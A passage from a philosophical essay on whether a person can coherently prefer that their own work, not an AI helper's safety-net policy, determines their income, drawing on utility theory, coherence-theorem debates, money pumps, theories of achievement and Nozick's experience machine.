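We can remove this difference by supposing that you were going to earn $1,000,100. The floor helper foresees this, gives you nothing and leaves. It is now as inactive as Black, and you earned every dollar you have. Most people would probably say that you made your own fortune. But if you had been idle, you would still have had $1,000,000, so the second view's complaint applies to all but the last $100. The original $250 gift therefore affects whether you can claim the entire fortune as your own work, but it does little to explain the second view's complaint.

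Black would have taken over Jones's decision, whereas the helper would have let you be idle and paid you anyway. You therefore have more freedom than Jones, because you have regulative control over whether you work. Frankfurt accepts that it is "in a way up to" Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black, but this gives Jones little choice, since the alternative is for Black to control him. You can choose between earning a fortune and living idly on one, as a commenter on *Free to Optimize* pointed out.

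So you did steer your working life, and you decided how much of the money would be your own. The second view gives no reason to deny either. The first view is also right that you steered in the sense of acting on the situation in front of you, since you had $250 in the bank, the helper was gone, and your work brought in the rest. The second view is right about your power to change the final sum, given how the helper would have responded. You had that power only above $1,000,000. Below that level, the helper had taken it away, although you lost only the ability to end up with less.

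## Can a utility function cover how a decision was made?

Formally, a utility function can cover how a decision was made, because the mathematics of utility restricts how you rank outcomes but not what counts as an outcome. For example, it can include your dislike of having lost the ability to end up with less money, even though that dislike won't show in your bank balance. Unfortunately, the same reasoning allows almost any other preference, however strange.

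### What counts as an outcome

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem about utility in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, such as a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of B, and it makes four assumptions:

- You can compare any two lotteries.
- If you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C.
- If B falls between A and C in your ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to you as B.
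- If you prefer A to B, you still do when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

If your preferences meet these conditions, you can give every outcome a number so that you always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

The proof doesn't restrict what the outcomes can be. Suppose you rank three ways a year could go, from best to worst: you end with $1,000,000 after a gift from the fixed-gift helper, you end with $1,000,000 after a gift from the floor helper, or you end with nothing. The best year has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the middle year is exactly as good to you as a lottery with a 95 per cent chance of the best year and a 5 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.95, which is 0.05 less than if the same money had come with the fixed-gift helper.

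Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the outcomes in the theorem can be either states of the world at one time or whole histories. In the $250 case, the state is your closing balance, and the history also includes your work and the gift. Even the history may not be enough for the second view, because the floor helper and the fixed-gift helper can produce identical histories. To tell them apart, the outcome must also include the helper's policy, or the reasoning that produces it.

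### Chairs and mangoes

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended a broad idea of outcomes that includes how a choice was made. In one of his examples, you see the most comfortable chair at a garden party. You would be delighted if the host made you sit in it, but when the choice is yours, you take a worse one. In another, you love mangoes and might refuse to take the last one from a fruit basket, yet be very pleased if somebody forced it on you.

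Sen argues that you may still be maximizing when you choose a chair or a piece of fruit you seem to like less, because you are ranking comprehensive outcomes, which include how the choice was made as well as what you end up with. Taking the best chair for yourself is a different comprehensive outcome from having your host put you there.

Preferences like these can depend on who chooses and on the menu, the set of options they choose from. Dependence on the menu seems to break a standard rule called *contraction consistency*, which requires that if you choose something from a large menu, you also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Suppose you take a mango from a basket of two mangoes and an apple, but take the apple when the basket holds only one mango and the apple. You have broken the rule if outcomes are described only by which fruit you take, but not if taking the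 last mango counts as a separate outcome, because that outcome wasn't on the larger menu.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells a similar example that Sen used in 1993. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You choose a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, you take the small one to be polite. Your preferences appear circular unless the description of the outcomes includes politeness.

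According to the first view in the dialogue about the $250, you wouldn't have complained if the AI had been able to give only $250. This is also a preference about a menu, but the menu is the helper's. A $250 gift from someone who could have given a million is a different comprehensive outcome from a $250 gift from someone who had nothing more to give.

But the chooser and the menu don't cover every case. A fixed-gift helper with millions in the bank could still give everyone $250. A floor helper with the same funds and the same possible gifts could also give you $250. The two differ only in the rule they follow.

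### Writing the process into the outcome

Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) uses a notation that can express such a rule. Sandbu writes a comprehensive outcome as a pair (x, a), where x is the narrow outcome and a is the process that led to it. He then defines two conditions that are easy to confuse.

You are *process-indifferent* if, for any narrow outcome x and any two processes a and b, you find (x, a) and (x, b) equally good. Your preferences are *process-separable* if the process never changes how you rank the narrow outcomes, so if you prefer (x, a) to (y, a), you also prefer (x, b) to (y, b).

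Sandbu's example is a runner who ranks a fair win first, then an unfair win, a fair loss and an unfair loss. She isn't process-indifferent, because she would rather win fairly than unfairly. But her preferences are process-separable, since she prefers winning to losing whether the race is fair or not. Here she is beside three other possible runners:

| Runner | Ranking, best first | Process-indifferent? | Process-separable? |
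|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about winning | Either win; either loss | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbu's runner | Fair win; unfair win; fair loss; unfair loss | No | Yes |
| Would rather lose fairly than win unfairly | Fair win; fair loss; unfair win; unfair loss | No | Yes |
| Finds an unfair win worst of all | Fair win; fair loss; unfair loss; unfair win | No | No |

All four runners have a complete ranking with no cycles, so the usual axioms of choice hold for all of them as long as each outcome is a full pair of result and process. Now suppose an observer records only wins and losses, and every option in a given choice involves the same process. The first three runners always choose to win, so their choices obey contraction consistency, and the observer could describe them with a utility function that depends only on winning. The fourth runner would choose to win a fair race and lose an unfair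 one, which would look inconsistent to this observer.

Separability gives less protection when the options involve different processes. The third runner chooses a fair loss over an unfair win, although she chooses to win in every other race. Sandbu's runner would still choose the unfair win, because she prefers any win to any loss.

### The two helpers in this notation

Here "fixed" and "floor" are the two helpers' policies. On the second view, ($1,000,000, fixed) is better than ($1,000,000, floor), so the preference is not process-indifferent. It can still be process-separable, because you can prefer more money to less under either policy.

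A simple utility function shows how this could work. Let x be your total in dollars, and let m be the added-dollar measure, which at earnings of $999,750 is 1 with the fixed-gift and flat-grant helpers and 0 with the floor and target helpers. Let k be the amount of money you would give up for your work to count in full. Then your utility could be:

U(x, m) = x − k(1 − m)

If k is $100,000, the fixed-gift helper's $1,000,000 is worth the full amount to you, the floor helper's $1,000,000 is worth $900,000, and the target helper's $1,999,750 is worth $1,899,750. You would still prefer the target helper. If you cared much more about steering and k were $1,000,000, the target helper's gift would be worth $999,750 to you, and you would narrowly prefer the fixed-gift helper.

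The function is path-dependent, it takes one line to write down, and a helper could use it to compare policies, though nobody has to value their work in exactly this way.

The process limits which outcomes are possible, which complicates checking separability. To check it in full, you would have to ask whether $1,000,000 is better than $500,000 under the floor policy. But nobody ends up with $500,000 under that policy, so you can only imagine the comparison. In practice, you can check only totals of $1,000,000 or more.

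### A preference that your choices can't reveal

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, a method called *revealed preference*. Sandbu identifies a kind of process preference that this method will always miss, because no choice of yours can reveal that you want someone else to freely choose in a certain way. For example, you may want a friend to visit because she feels like it. If she came because you had made that choice for her, you wouldn't have got what you wanted.

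A preference between the two helpers' policies is easier to reveal. Before the year starts, you could be offered the chance to pay $100 to replace your floor helper with a fixed-gift helper. Paying would be good evidence that you preferred the fixed-gift policy, since you would be giving up a safety net as well as the money. It wouldn't show why you preferred that policy, because you might want it only because you know you work harder without a safety net.

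But suppose you want the helper to hold back of its own accord, as a tactful friend would. If you choose a tactful helper from a catalogue, or order your current one to be tactful, its restraint is partly your doing. So you can tell the helper about this wish, but you can't demonstrate it by choosing.

Whether your utility function can include such a wish then depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just patterns in your choices, it can't, because there is no pattern here to represent. If they are judgments about which outcome is better, you can rank these two cases like any others, and the theorem will assign them numbers. The second view doesn't need such a wish, because you could want a helper to leave you room to steer your own life even if the helper had no choice.

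### If anything can be an outcome

Once outcomes can include anything, a utility function may rule out little. Shah shows this with a construction that works for any agent. Let h be everything that has happened so far and d be what the agent does next. Set U(h, d) = 1 if the agent would do d after h, and 0 if it wouldn't. The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less, so the agent maximizes this function whatever it does.

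Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". Both maximize a utility function in this sense, although neither seems to have goals. He was disputing the argument that a very intelligent AI must look like a utility maximizer and will therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concluded that Shah was broadly correct but the issue was more complicated. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used, though not in his general conclusion.

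Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar point with an airline. An airline can take your money and bring you back to where you started, which looks like a money pump, but you don't mind because you wanted the trip. The twitching robot might likewise care about whole histories, and if preferences can cover whole histories, any behaviour might be what somebody wants.

The formal "yes" is therefore weak support for the second view. You might object only to gifts that a helper chose on a Tuesday, and a utility function could represent that too. Restricting utility functions to snapshots would restore some content to the theory, but it would leave out too much. As Shah acknowledges, utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything we are interested in. For example, a photograph of the podium may look the same after a fair race and an unfair one.

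However, you can't learn anything from Shah's function until you know what the agent does. The second view's preference is a rule that you can state beforehand and apply to new cases. It rules out a helper that waits until December and makes up any shortfall, but it allows the flat grant. Someone who claimed to hold this preference but was happy with the December helper would need to explain the apparent inconsistency. The preference can therefore tell us a lot about what a person would accept, even if merely knowing that they have a utility function tells us very little.

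### When should two outcomes count as different?

The philosopher John Broome had already raised the emptiness problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou explains it with Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, but Maurice says that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If these are two different outcomes, he can rank staying at home when it isn't cowardly first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home when it is cowardly last, so his preferences are no longer circular.

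Broome worries that if you can always split one outcome into two, no set of preferences is ever inconsistent. He therefore proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. An alternative is to allow any distinction but require you to be indifferent between outcomes when no difference between them justifies a preference.

Much of the helper's algorithm fails this test. The order in which a floor helper adds numbers gives you no reason to prefer it to another, and neither does the length of its search, so on Broome's principle helpers that differ only in these ways produce the same outcome. You may have a reason to care whether a helper runs a detailed simulation of your mind, but only on grounds such as privacy.

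The case for letting a utility function depend on the helper's policy is much stronger. It is ordinary to want your work to affect your total. If this desire is rational, then $1,000,000 with the floor helper and $1,000,000 with the fixed-gift helper are different outcomes.

Broome's answer is awkward for anyone who says "My utility function is not up for grabs." That statement sounds like what Mamou calls *moderate Humeanism*, after the philosopher David Hume. On this view, no preference is irrational by itself, and your preferences only have to be consistent with each other to be rational. Broome argues that a moderate Humean can't use either of his remedies, since both require calling certain preferences irrational. If he is right, someone who holds the second view must give a reason for minding the floor helper or accept that consistency doesn't restrict what anyone can prefer.

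Mamou thinks the moderate Humean can avoid this problem. Decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the person making it. Whether the description is a good one is a question for another theory, which Mamou thinks philosophers still need to develop. The policy would then belong in the outcome because you care about it, whether or not you ought to. This is also safer for you, because a floor helper that could drop any preference it judged irrational might drop yours.

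We would still need to know whether you care about the policy or have just found a convenient excuse. In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier tries to defend Humeanism without accepting every excuse. As Mamou describes it, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers staying at home, when the alternative was Rome, to going mountaineering. Nobody can face that choice, because the two options come from different menus. But if Maurice has the preference, it supports his claim that the alternatives matter to him. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational.

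Mamou objects that a single comparison can test the wrong thing. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but hers arise because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no special feelings about staying at home instead of mountaineering, so she may fail Dreier's test even though her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's.

The same mistake is possible with the helpers. You might prefer the fixed-gift helper to the floor helper because you want your work to affect your total, or because you hate having a machine forecast your life. A second comparison, using a floor helper that makes no forecast and pays any shortfall in December, can separate these reasons. If you still object, you care about the policy. If you no longer object, and you don't care when the payment comes, your objection was to the forecasting, and your utility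 function needs to include something about the algorithm.

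## Does such a preference make a person's choices inconsistent or unstable?

A preference can fit into a utility function and still be a bad one to live by. Someone who shares the unease behind the first view might fear that a trader could take all your money, or that your ranking would change with every trade you made. They might also fear that a tiny change in the helper's thinking would spoil a good year, or that you would drop the preference after thinking it through.

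### Can a trader drain your account?

Suppose that steering your own life is worth $10,000 to you. You have a floor helper and will earn $999,750. Before the year begins, a trader offers to replace your helper with a fixed-gift helper for $100. You accept, even though you will earn the same amount and receive $250 from either helper, and so will end with $999,900 instead of $1,000,000.

To anyone who sees only your bank balance, this looks like a reversal. If one helper let you choose between $999,900 and $1,000,000, you would take the larger sum, yet you have just chosen the smaller one. The reversal disappears if we include the helper's policy and take off $10,000 whenever your work can't change your total:

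| Position | Money | Worth to you |
|---|---|---|
| Floor helper, before any trade | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Fixed-gift helper, after paying $100 | $999,900 | $999,900 |
| Floor helper again, after paying another $100 | $999,800 | $989,800 |

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to you, that leaves you where you began but poorer. The trader can't build one here. She has sold you the switch once, but she can't charge you to switch back, because the last row is the worst of the three. You would return to the floor helper only if she paid you at least $10,000, and you would then pay her at most $10,000 to switch again, so at best she would break even on the round trip. This is true even if the floor helper refunds her fees, because $1,000,000 with that helper is still worth only $990,000 to you.

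For comparison, *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) describes a system that always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If it paid a cent for each swap, after three swaps it would have its cookie back and be three cents poorer. No set of values fits these choices, because the cookie would have to be worth more than itself.

The trader could exploit you in a similar way if you considered the process only some of the time. Suppose you care about steering when she describes the fixed-gift helper, but look only at your balance when she offers you $50 to take the floor helper back. You pay $100 to switch and accept $50 to switch back, which leaves you with your old helper and $999,950. She can do this again tomorrow. The pump works because you switch between two rankings, so you would be safe if you kept to either one.

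The preference leaves you $100 poorer, but you get something for the money. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley counts a strategy as *dominated* if another is better in some respect you care about and worse in none. Keeping the floor helper is better for your balance but worse for your control over it, so it doesn't dominate switching.

### What if your ranking depends on what you already have?

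Path-dependence also has a stricter meaning, in which your ranking of the same options changes with the trades you have already made. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, discussed such preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). One of his examples is a person who prefers New York to Boston if they came from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York if they came from Philadelphia. Another is someone who, given either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza, won't swap it for the other.

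No utility function over toppings describes the pizza eater, who refuses to swap either topping for the other. If the two toppings had equal utility, the eater would be willing to make a free swap. Refusing both swaps also prevents a trader from draining the eater's money through repeated trades. Wentworth compares the eater to a committee that needs unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each blocks the swap that the other would like. He argues that such a committee, whose members each have an ordinary utility function, can represent any set of preferences without cycles.

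Wentworth fits the traveller into this scheme by splitting New York into two states, "New York (from DC)" and "New York (from Philadelphia)". An observer sees the same city in both, but the full description includes something the observer can't see. He thinks financial markets work like this. Two markets with identical prices may respond differently to the same offer because different people hold the wealth.

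You could be divided in the same way as this committee. One part of you wants the safety net and prefers the floor helper, while another wants to steer and prefers the fixed-gift helper. If neither part gives way, you keep whichever helper you started with.

Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, persuaded Wentworth that such a committee passes up certain gains, even though nobody can exploit it. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, Wentworth withdrew his earlier claim. In their example, David and John share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less than either. John would block a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would block a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can be stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni.

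The remedy is a contract in which each gives up one veto. This might be a bad deal for David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up more often than chances to get anchovy, so the contract uses a random draw to choose which vetoes lapse. Wentworth and Lorell show that, with the right probabilities, the pair can expect to get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

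The same can happen with your helpers. Suppose your helper gives you a fixed $250. The trader offers to swap it for a floor helper, and will then offer to swap the floor helper for one that gives a fixed $350. The part of you that wants to steer blocks the first swap, and the part that wants safety would block the second. You keep the $250 helper, although both parts prefer the $350 one.

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only one way of choosing, which he called a "myopic veto rule". He agrees that this rule leads to dominated strategies, but thinks other rules avoid them. For example, if you know both offers are coming, you could accept the floor helper temporarily because the larger fixed gift comes next. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that it is odd for a committee to ignore the future while trading but plan ahead when signing a contract,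 although this could happen if a designer or evolution had shaped its preferences beforehand.

The opposite danger is being too willing to trade. Starting with the fixed $350, you might trade it for the floor helper and then trade that for the fixed $250, since you have no firm preference against either step. Thornley's solution is never to choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Having given up $350, you would refuse $250. He argues that this rule never makes you act against your preferences, provided that you know what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and have consistent firm preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems supporting the same conclusion and rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim.

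Whoever is right, a preference about helpers doesn't have to be path-dependent in this strict sense. If steering is worth $10,000 to you, you will pay up to $10,000 for the fixed-gift helper and demand at least $10,000 to give it up, whichever helper you have now. Your preference would be path-dependent if you would pay no more than $2,000 to get the fixed-gift helper but wanted $50,000 to part with it. Nothing in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests that the second view involves such a gap. On that view, it matters how you came to have the money, but not which trades you made while choosing a helper.

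Once you have lived a year with a floor helper, you can no longer exchange it for a year with a fixed-gift helper. Similarly, Wentworth says the traveller can't have a preference between the two New Yorks, because there is no direct way to get from one to the other. You can still think one year would have been better than the other, but nobody can make money from that opinion.

### Do coherence theorems rule out caring about the process?

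Writers on AI safety often appeal to *coherence theorems*, which supposedly show that an agent either acts as if it maximizes expected utility or is liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and concluded that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can compare all the options and never ranks them in a circle. Money-pump arguments can establish the claim only with further assumptions, such as that the agent won't use a rule like Thornley's.

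*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves a result for a much simpler world, in which nothing happens by chance and only the final state has value. An agent in such a world might always stay where it is, even though it can move from any state to any other at every step. Because it turns down every other state wherever it starts, its choices can be the best ones only if all final states are equally good. In that case, any other behaviour would be just as good.

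However, the proof assumes that the agent places no value on the earlier steps. If it could value them, it might simply like staying put, and its behaviour would make sense. Because the theorem excludes preferences about the process by assumption, it can't show that anything is wrong with them. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* similarly restricts its interesting results to goals about the distant future because, as in Shah's construction, goals about whole histories can fit any behaviour.

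You can pursue a distant goal and also care how you act along the way. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* described this as a third possibility, besides having only a distant goal or having preferences too loose for coherence to constrain. The commenter's example was Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour and integrity. You are in a similar position if you want a large total and also want a say in how large it is.

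Coherence still restricts the part of your preferences that concerns the total. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* compares this to an electric field. You can produce any field by arranging charges, but only certain fields are possible in empty space away from them. If the only part of the process you care about is the helper's policy, your choices about money should follow ordinary rules once you have your helper. If you keep swapping a $50,000 job for a $60,000 one and back again for no other reason, your views about helpers don't explain it.

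### Can a small change in the helper make a large difference?

The first view's comparison with a less detailed forecast suggests that the person's preference is brittle, and that at some point one more detail might reverse it.

To see whether there is, imagine a helper that forecasts only whether you will work as usual, earning $999,750, or do nothing. It gives $250 if it expects you to work and $1,000,000 if it expects you to be idle. Whichever you do, its forecast has the same chance of being right. As on the second view, the forecast changes with your decision:

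| Chance that the forecast is right | Average total if you are idle | Average total if you work | Share of your earnings that counts | Deduction for lost steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,125 | $1,499,875 | 100% | $0 |
| 90% | $900,025 | $1,099,975 | 20% | $8,000 |
| 99% | $990,002.50 | $1,009,997.50 | 2% | $9,800 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0% | $10,000 |

The fourth column applies the added-dollar measure to a whole year's work. It divides the difference between the two averages by the $999,750 you earn. The last column subtracts $10,000 if none of your earnings count, and proportionally less if some do.

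At 50 per cent accuracy, the forecast is no better than a coin toss, so the gift is a matter of luck and on average you keep the full benefit of your work. You gradually lose that benefit as the forecast improves. Going from 99 to 100 per cent accuracy costs you another $200 of value, so there is no sudden drop when the helper becomes perfect.

Some small changes in a helper's code would still make a large difference. Changing one line might turn a floor helper into a fixed-gift helper and remove the whole $10,000 deduction. But it would also cut your total after an idle year from $1,000,000 to $250. It is reasonable to care about such a change, just as it is reasonable to care about a misplaced decimal point in a bank transfer.

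The graded answer leaves several things vague. As with the blurry forecast, you have to decide whether to measure a single dollar or a whole year's work. You also might not think half the control is worth half as much. Perhaps you want a reasonable amount of influence and care little about having more. If a helper matched every dollar you earned, the formula would add a $10,000 bonus, which you may see no reason to want.

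The $10,000 figure is also too exact. You may be sure that you would pay $5,000 to steer your own life and that you would not pay $20,000, but have no opinion about many of the prices in between. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, but many people would still have no preference.

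Within that range of prices, you resemble Wentworth's committee, and you could miss a gain or end up with a loss over a series of trades. It would be sensible to look ahead and to remember what you have turned down. But being unsure how much you value control over your life is no more contradictory than being unsure how much you value the album.

### Would you keep the preference after thinking it over?

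A commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggested that the preference might exist because most of the agents that could steer our ancestors' lives were selfish, so people who didn't resist would have ended up working for somebody else's benefit. If that is the whole explanation, you might lose interest in resisting once you were certain that the helper was on your side.

You can test this by imagining you have that certainty. If you no longer mind the floor helper, what you really wanted was protection from people who might use you. If you still want your work to affect your total, the preference remains after the discovery, whatever its origin. Evolution probably also explains much of why parents love their children, and few parents love them less after learning this.

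You might also have this preference because a safety net would make you lazy. Yudkowsky briefly considers changing people so that they don't relax when they expect help, but says he would usually look for ways to change the environment first. If you were changed this way and worked just as hard with either helper, but still preferred the fixed gift, you would value steering for more than its effect on your habits.

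Reflection might also make you value steering less. The fixed-gift helper leaves you with $250 after an idle year, and you might be idle because you were seriously ill. If you had pictured only a year of successful work, you may decide after picturing a year in hospital that the floor matters more to you than the control. You would have changed your mind because of something you had overlooked, and you would now choose the floor helper as consistently as you had chosen the fixed gift before.

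If nothing you learn changes your mind, you have no reason to get rid of the preference just to make yourself easier to help. Suppose a pill would make you care only about money. After taking it, you would choose $1,000,000 with the floor helper over $999,900 with the fixed-gift helper. By your present values that is a loss of $9,900, so you should refuse the pill. The members of Wentworth and Lorell's committee, by contrast, would all agree to change how they choose, because each expects to benefit. This kind of stability doesn't show that a preference is sensible, since someone who hated gifts chosen on Tuesdays could refuse a similar pill for the same reason.

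### What if you can't tell which helper you have?

You may never find out which helper you had, even after a year's work. You can still act on the preference by weighing each possibility by its probability, as you would with any other uncertain fact.

Suppose there is an even chance that your helper is a floor helper, so your $1,000,000 is worth $995,000 to you on average. Paying $100 for a guaranteed fixed-gift helper gives you $999,900, so you should pay. If somebody could inspect your helper first, there would be an even chance of learning that you already had a fixed-gift helper and could save the $100, so the inspection is worth up to $50 to you. After the year has ended, the same inspection might satisfy your curiosity, but it could no longer change what you choose.

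If you want to actually steer, and not just believe that you do, learning the truth later would change your estimate of how well the year had gone, but not how well it went. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* cared about bad things happening without their knowledge, and said they would not have the knowledge erased from their brain "and call it a success". Another replied that this separates success from fun, which for them depended entirely on brain states. Someone who thinks everything they want depends only on their brain states has no reason to mind a floor helper they never discover.

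For everyone else, the practical danger is fraud. A dishonest trader could charge you $100 every year for a switch that she never makes. As long as you kept working, your balance would be $999,900 each time, as she had promised. People who buy forged paintings lose money in a similar way, and wanting a real one doesn't make their choices inconsistent.

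## When is it reasonable to care how a result comes about?

A collector who insists on a genuine painting and a person who hates gifts chosen on Tuesdays may both have consistent preferences, but most people would find only the collector's reasonable. Part of what she wants is the painting's history. Defenders of the second view reply that you can care about the history of a fortune too. You care whether you earned your million or the AI gave it to you, even though you wouldn't mind which of you cured cancer.

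### Curing cancer and earning a living

Cancer is an awkward example, because many people would love to be the one who cured it. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2012) mentions such a cure in *The Value of Achievements* when she argues that an achievement has value beyond that of its product. Suppose a researcher has worked on a cure for thirty years when she hears that an AI found one yesterday. She will be delighted for the patients, and perhaps a little sorry for herself. But it would be monstrous to wish that the AI had withheld the cure for a month so that she could finish first, because patients would have died in the meantime.

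The same is true of money. If your children are hungry, you won't much care whether you or a neighbour pays for their dinner. In the $250 case, you were going to be comfortable anyway and nobody else needed the money, so you can reasonably care where it came from. The cancer and income cases therefore differ mostly in what else is at stake. In either case, it can be reasonable to want the result to be connected with you, as long as that wish doesn't harm anyone too much.

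Martin Sandbu, whose runner wanted to win fairly, calls the value of such a connection *dependent non-instrumental value*. A process has this value if it matters only through its relation to a result, but not as a means to it. For example, walking is a poor means of reaching a summit if you can take a helicopter. But climbers wouldn't be satisfied with the same number of steps on a gym machine, because they want the effort to end at the summit. Your work could have this value too. With a floor helper, you don't need to work to have $1,000,000, but you might still want to, and you might lose interest if the work had nothing to do with the money.

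This leaves open which relation between the work and the money matters. You might want your work to produce the money, or you might want the amount to depend on your work. The floor helper almost completely satisfies the first wish but frustrates the second.

### What makes an achievement valuable

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product may be worthless, as standing on top of Everest is. Reaching the top on foot is an achievement because it is hard, while reaching it by helicopter hardly counts as one. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for someone with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who struggle towards a goal with a hopelessly confused idea of what they are doing.

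Bradford argues that difficulty can make an activity more valuable, even though people usually try to avoid it. She points to hobbies. People bake their own bread when they could easily buy better bread, and they do it in their free time, when they can choose what seems worth doing for its own sake. Her explanation is that difficult activities exercise the will, which she counts, along with reason, among the capacities most characteristic of human beings. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that this account relies too heavily on the will, and that achievements can express any of a range of human capacities. On that view, earning $999,750 through talent, without much strain, could still be a valuable achievement.

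Bradford also rejects a requirement that sounds more like the second view, that a process counts as an achievement only if it would reliably lead to the same product, even in similar situations that didn't arise. She argues that real achievements can involve a lot of luck, and gives the development of penicillin as an example. She judges an achievement by how hard and how competently you actually worked. By that standard, your year was just as much of an achievement with the floor helper as it would have been with the fixed-gift helper.

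Games are a good test of whether a process can matter apart from its product, because the product is usually trivial. In *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka emphasizes achievement in explaining why games are valuable, while John Tasioulas thinks their main good is play.

Hurka starts from a definition by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that you could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. It also has rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching the goal, such as carrying the ball down the fairway, and the players accept those rules because they want to play. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he had one.

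A floor helper can turn a job into something like a game. If you know that it will make up any shortfall, working for your $1,000,000 means voluntarily taking on an unnecessary obstacle. If you don't know about the helper, you are more like a farmer who harvests by hand, not knowing that someone has left a machine in his barn.

Hurka also offers a rough way to measure the value of an achievement. Each goal you reach is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal you reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth seven units. Suppose instead that you reached a large goal through two smaller goals, and each of those through two even smaller ones. The large goal is worth seven units, the two in the middle are worth three each, and the four at the bottom are worth one each, so the total is seventeen. If bad luck had kept you from the large goal, the total would be only ten.

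A smaller goal counts in this way only if it helps bring about the larger one. Your work did help bring about your $1,000,000, since it earned all but $250. If your goal was to have a million, the helper even seems, by this measure, to have done you a favour, because you would otherwise have just missed it. So this account of why the journey matters doesn't yet support the second view's complaint.

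### Can your life be worse if you never notice?

The complaint also requires that something you never experience can matter. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank and feel as though you were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing you were in the tank. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people haven't manufactured.

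In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) restates this as an argument against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. The argument is that hedonism implies plugging in would be best for you, but it wouldn't be, so hedonism is false.

Most people seem to share the intuition. According to Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?*, Weijers (2014) found that 84 per cent of participants were averse to plugging in. But the participants might just prefer the life they already have, since many people who imagine learning that they are already in the machine say they wouldn't want to unplug.

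Bramble answers that the argument doesn't rely on what people would choose. Nozick asks about the choice only to help us see that life in the machine wouldn't be best. But a bias could affect that judgment too. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who valued accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters and gained food and status, so we may have inherited that attitude whether or not it is correct. Bramble thinks such explanations deserve serious consideration, but asks which intuitions about a good life we could still trust if we accepted them. He also finds the judgment against the machine highly intuitive, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

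Yudkowsky relies on the same idea when he distinguishes steering your life from merely believing that you do. He also relied on it when he told Toby Ord that identical brain states can contain different amounts of fun. He explained that he was describing what *should* be fun, and argued that if value depended only on brain states, the best life would be one of *wireheading*, or stimulating the brain directly to produce pleasure. Ord said that this made more sense, but that "Fun Theory" was then a strange name for a theory of the good life in which ordinary fun isn't what matters.

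If Nozick and Yudkowsky are right, you can't dismiss the second view just because you would feel the same with either helper. But in their examples, something is missing from the actual world. The person in the tank hasn't written a novel, and the puppet that someone loves has no feelings. In the $250 case, by contrast, you really did the work and earned $999,750 with the floor helper.

Nozick also mentions a slightly closer device, a *result machine* that would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. The floor helper would have provided your million if you had been idle, but it didn't do your work for you.

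### From doing it yourself to what the helper would have done

A climber might reach the top of Everest on foot, unaware that a helicopter was following her and would have carried her to the top if she had stopped. She has climbed Everest, but she would have reached the summit whatever she did. If she only wanted to climb the mountain herself, she has no complaint about the pilot. She has one only if she also wanted it to be up to her whether she reached the top.

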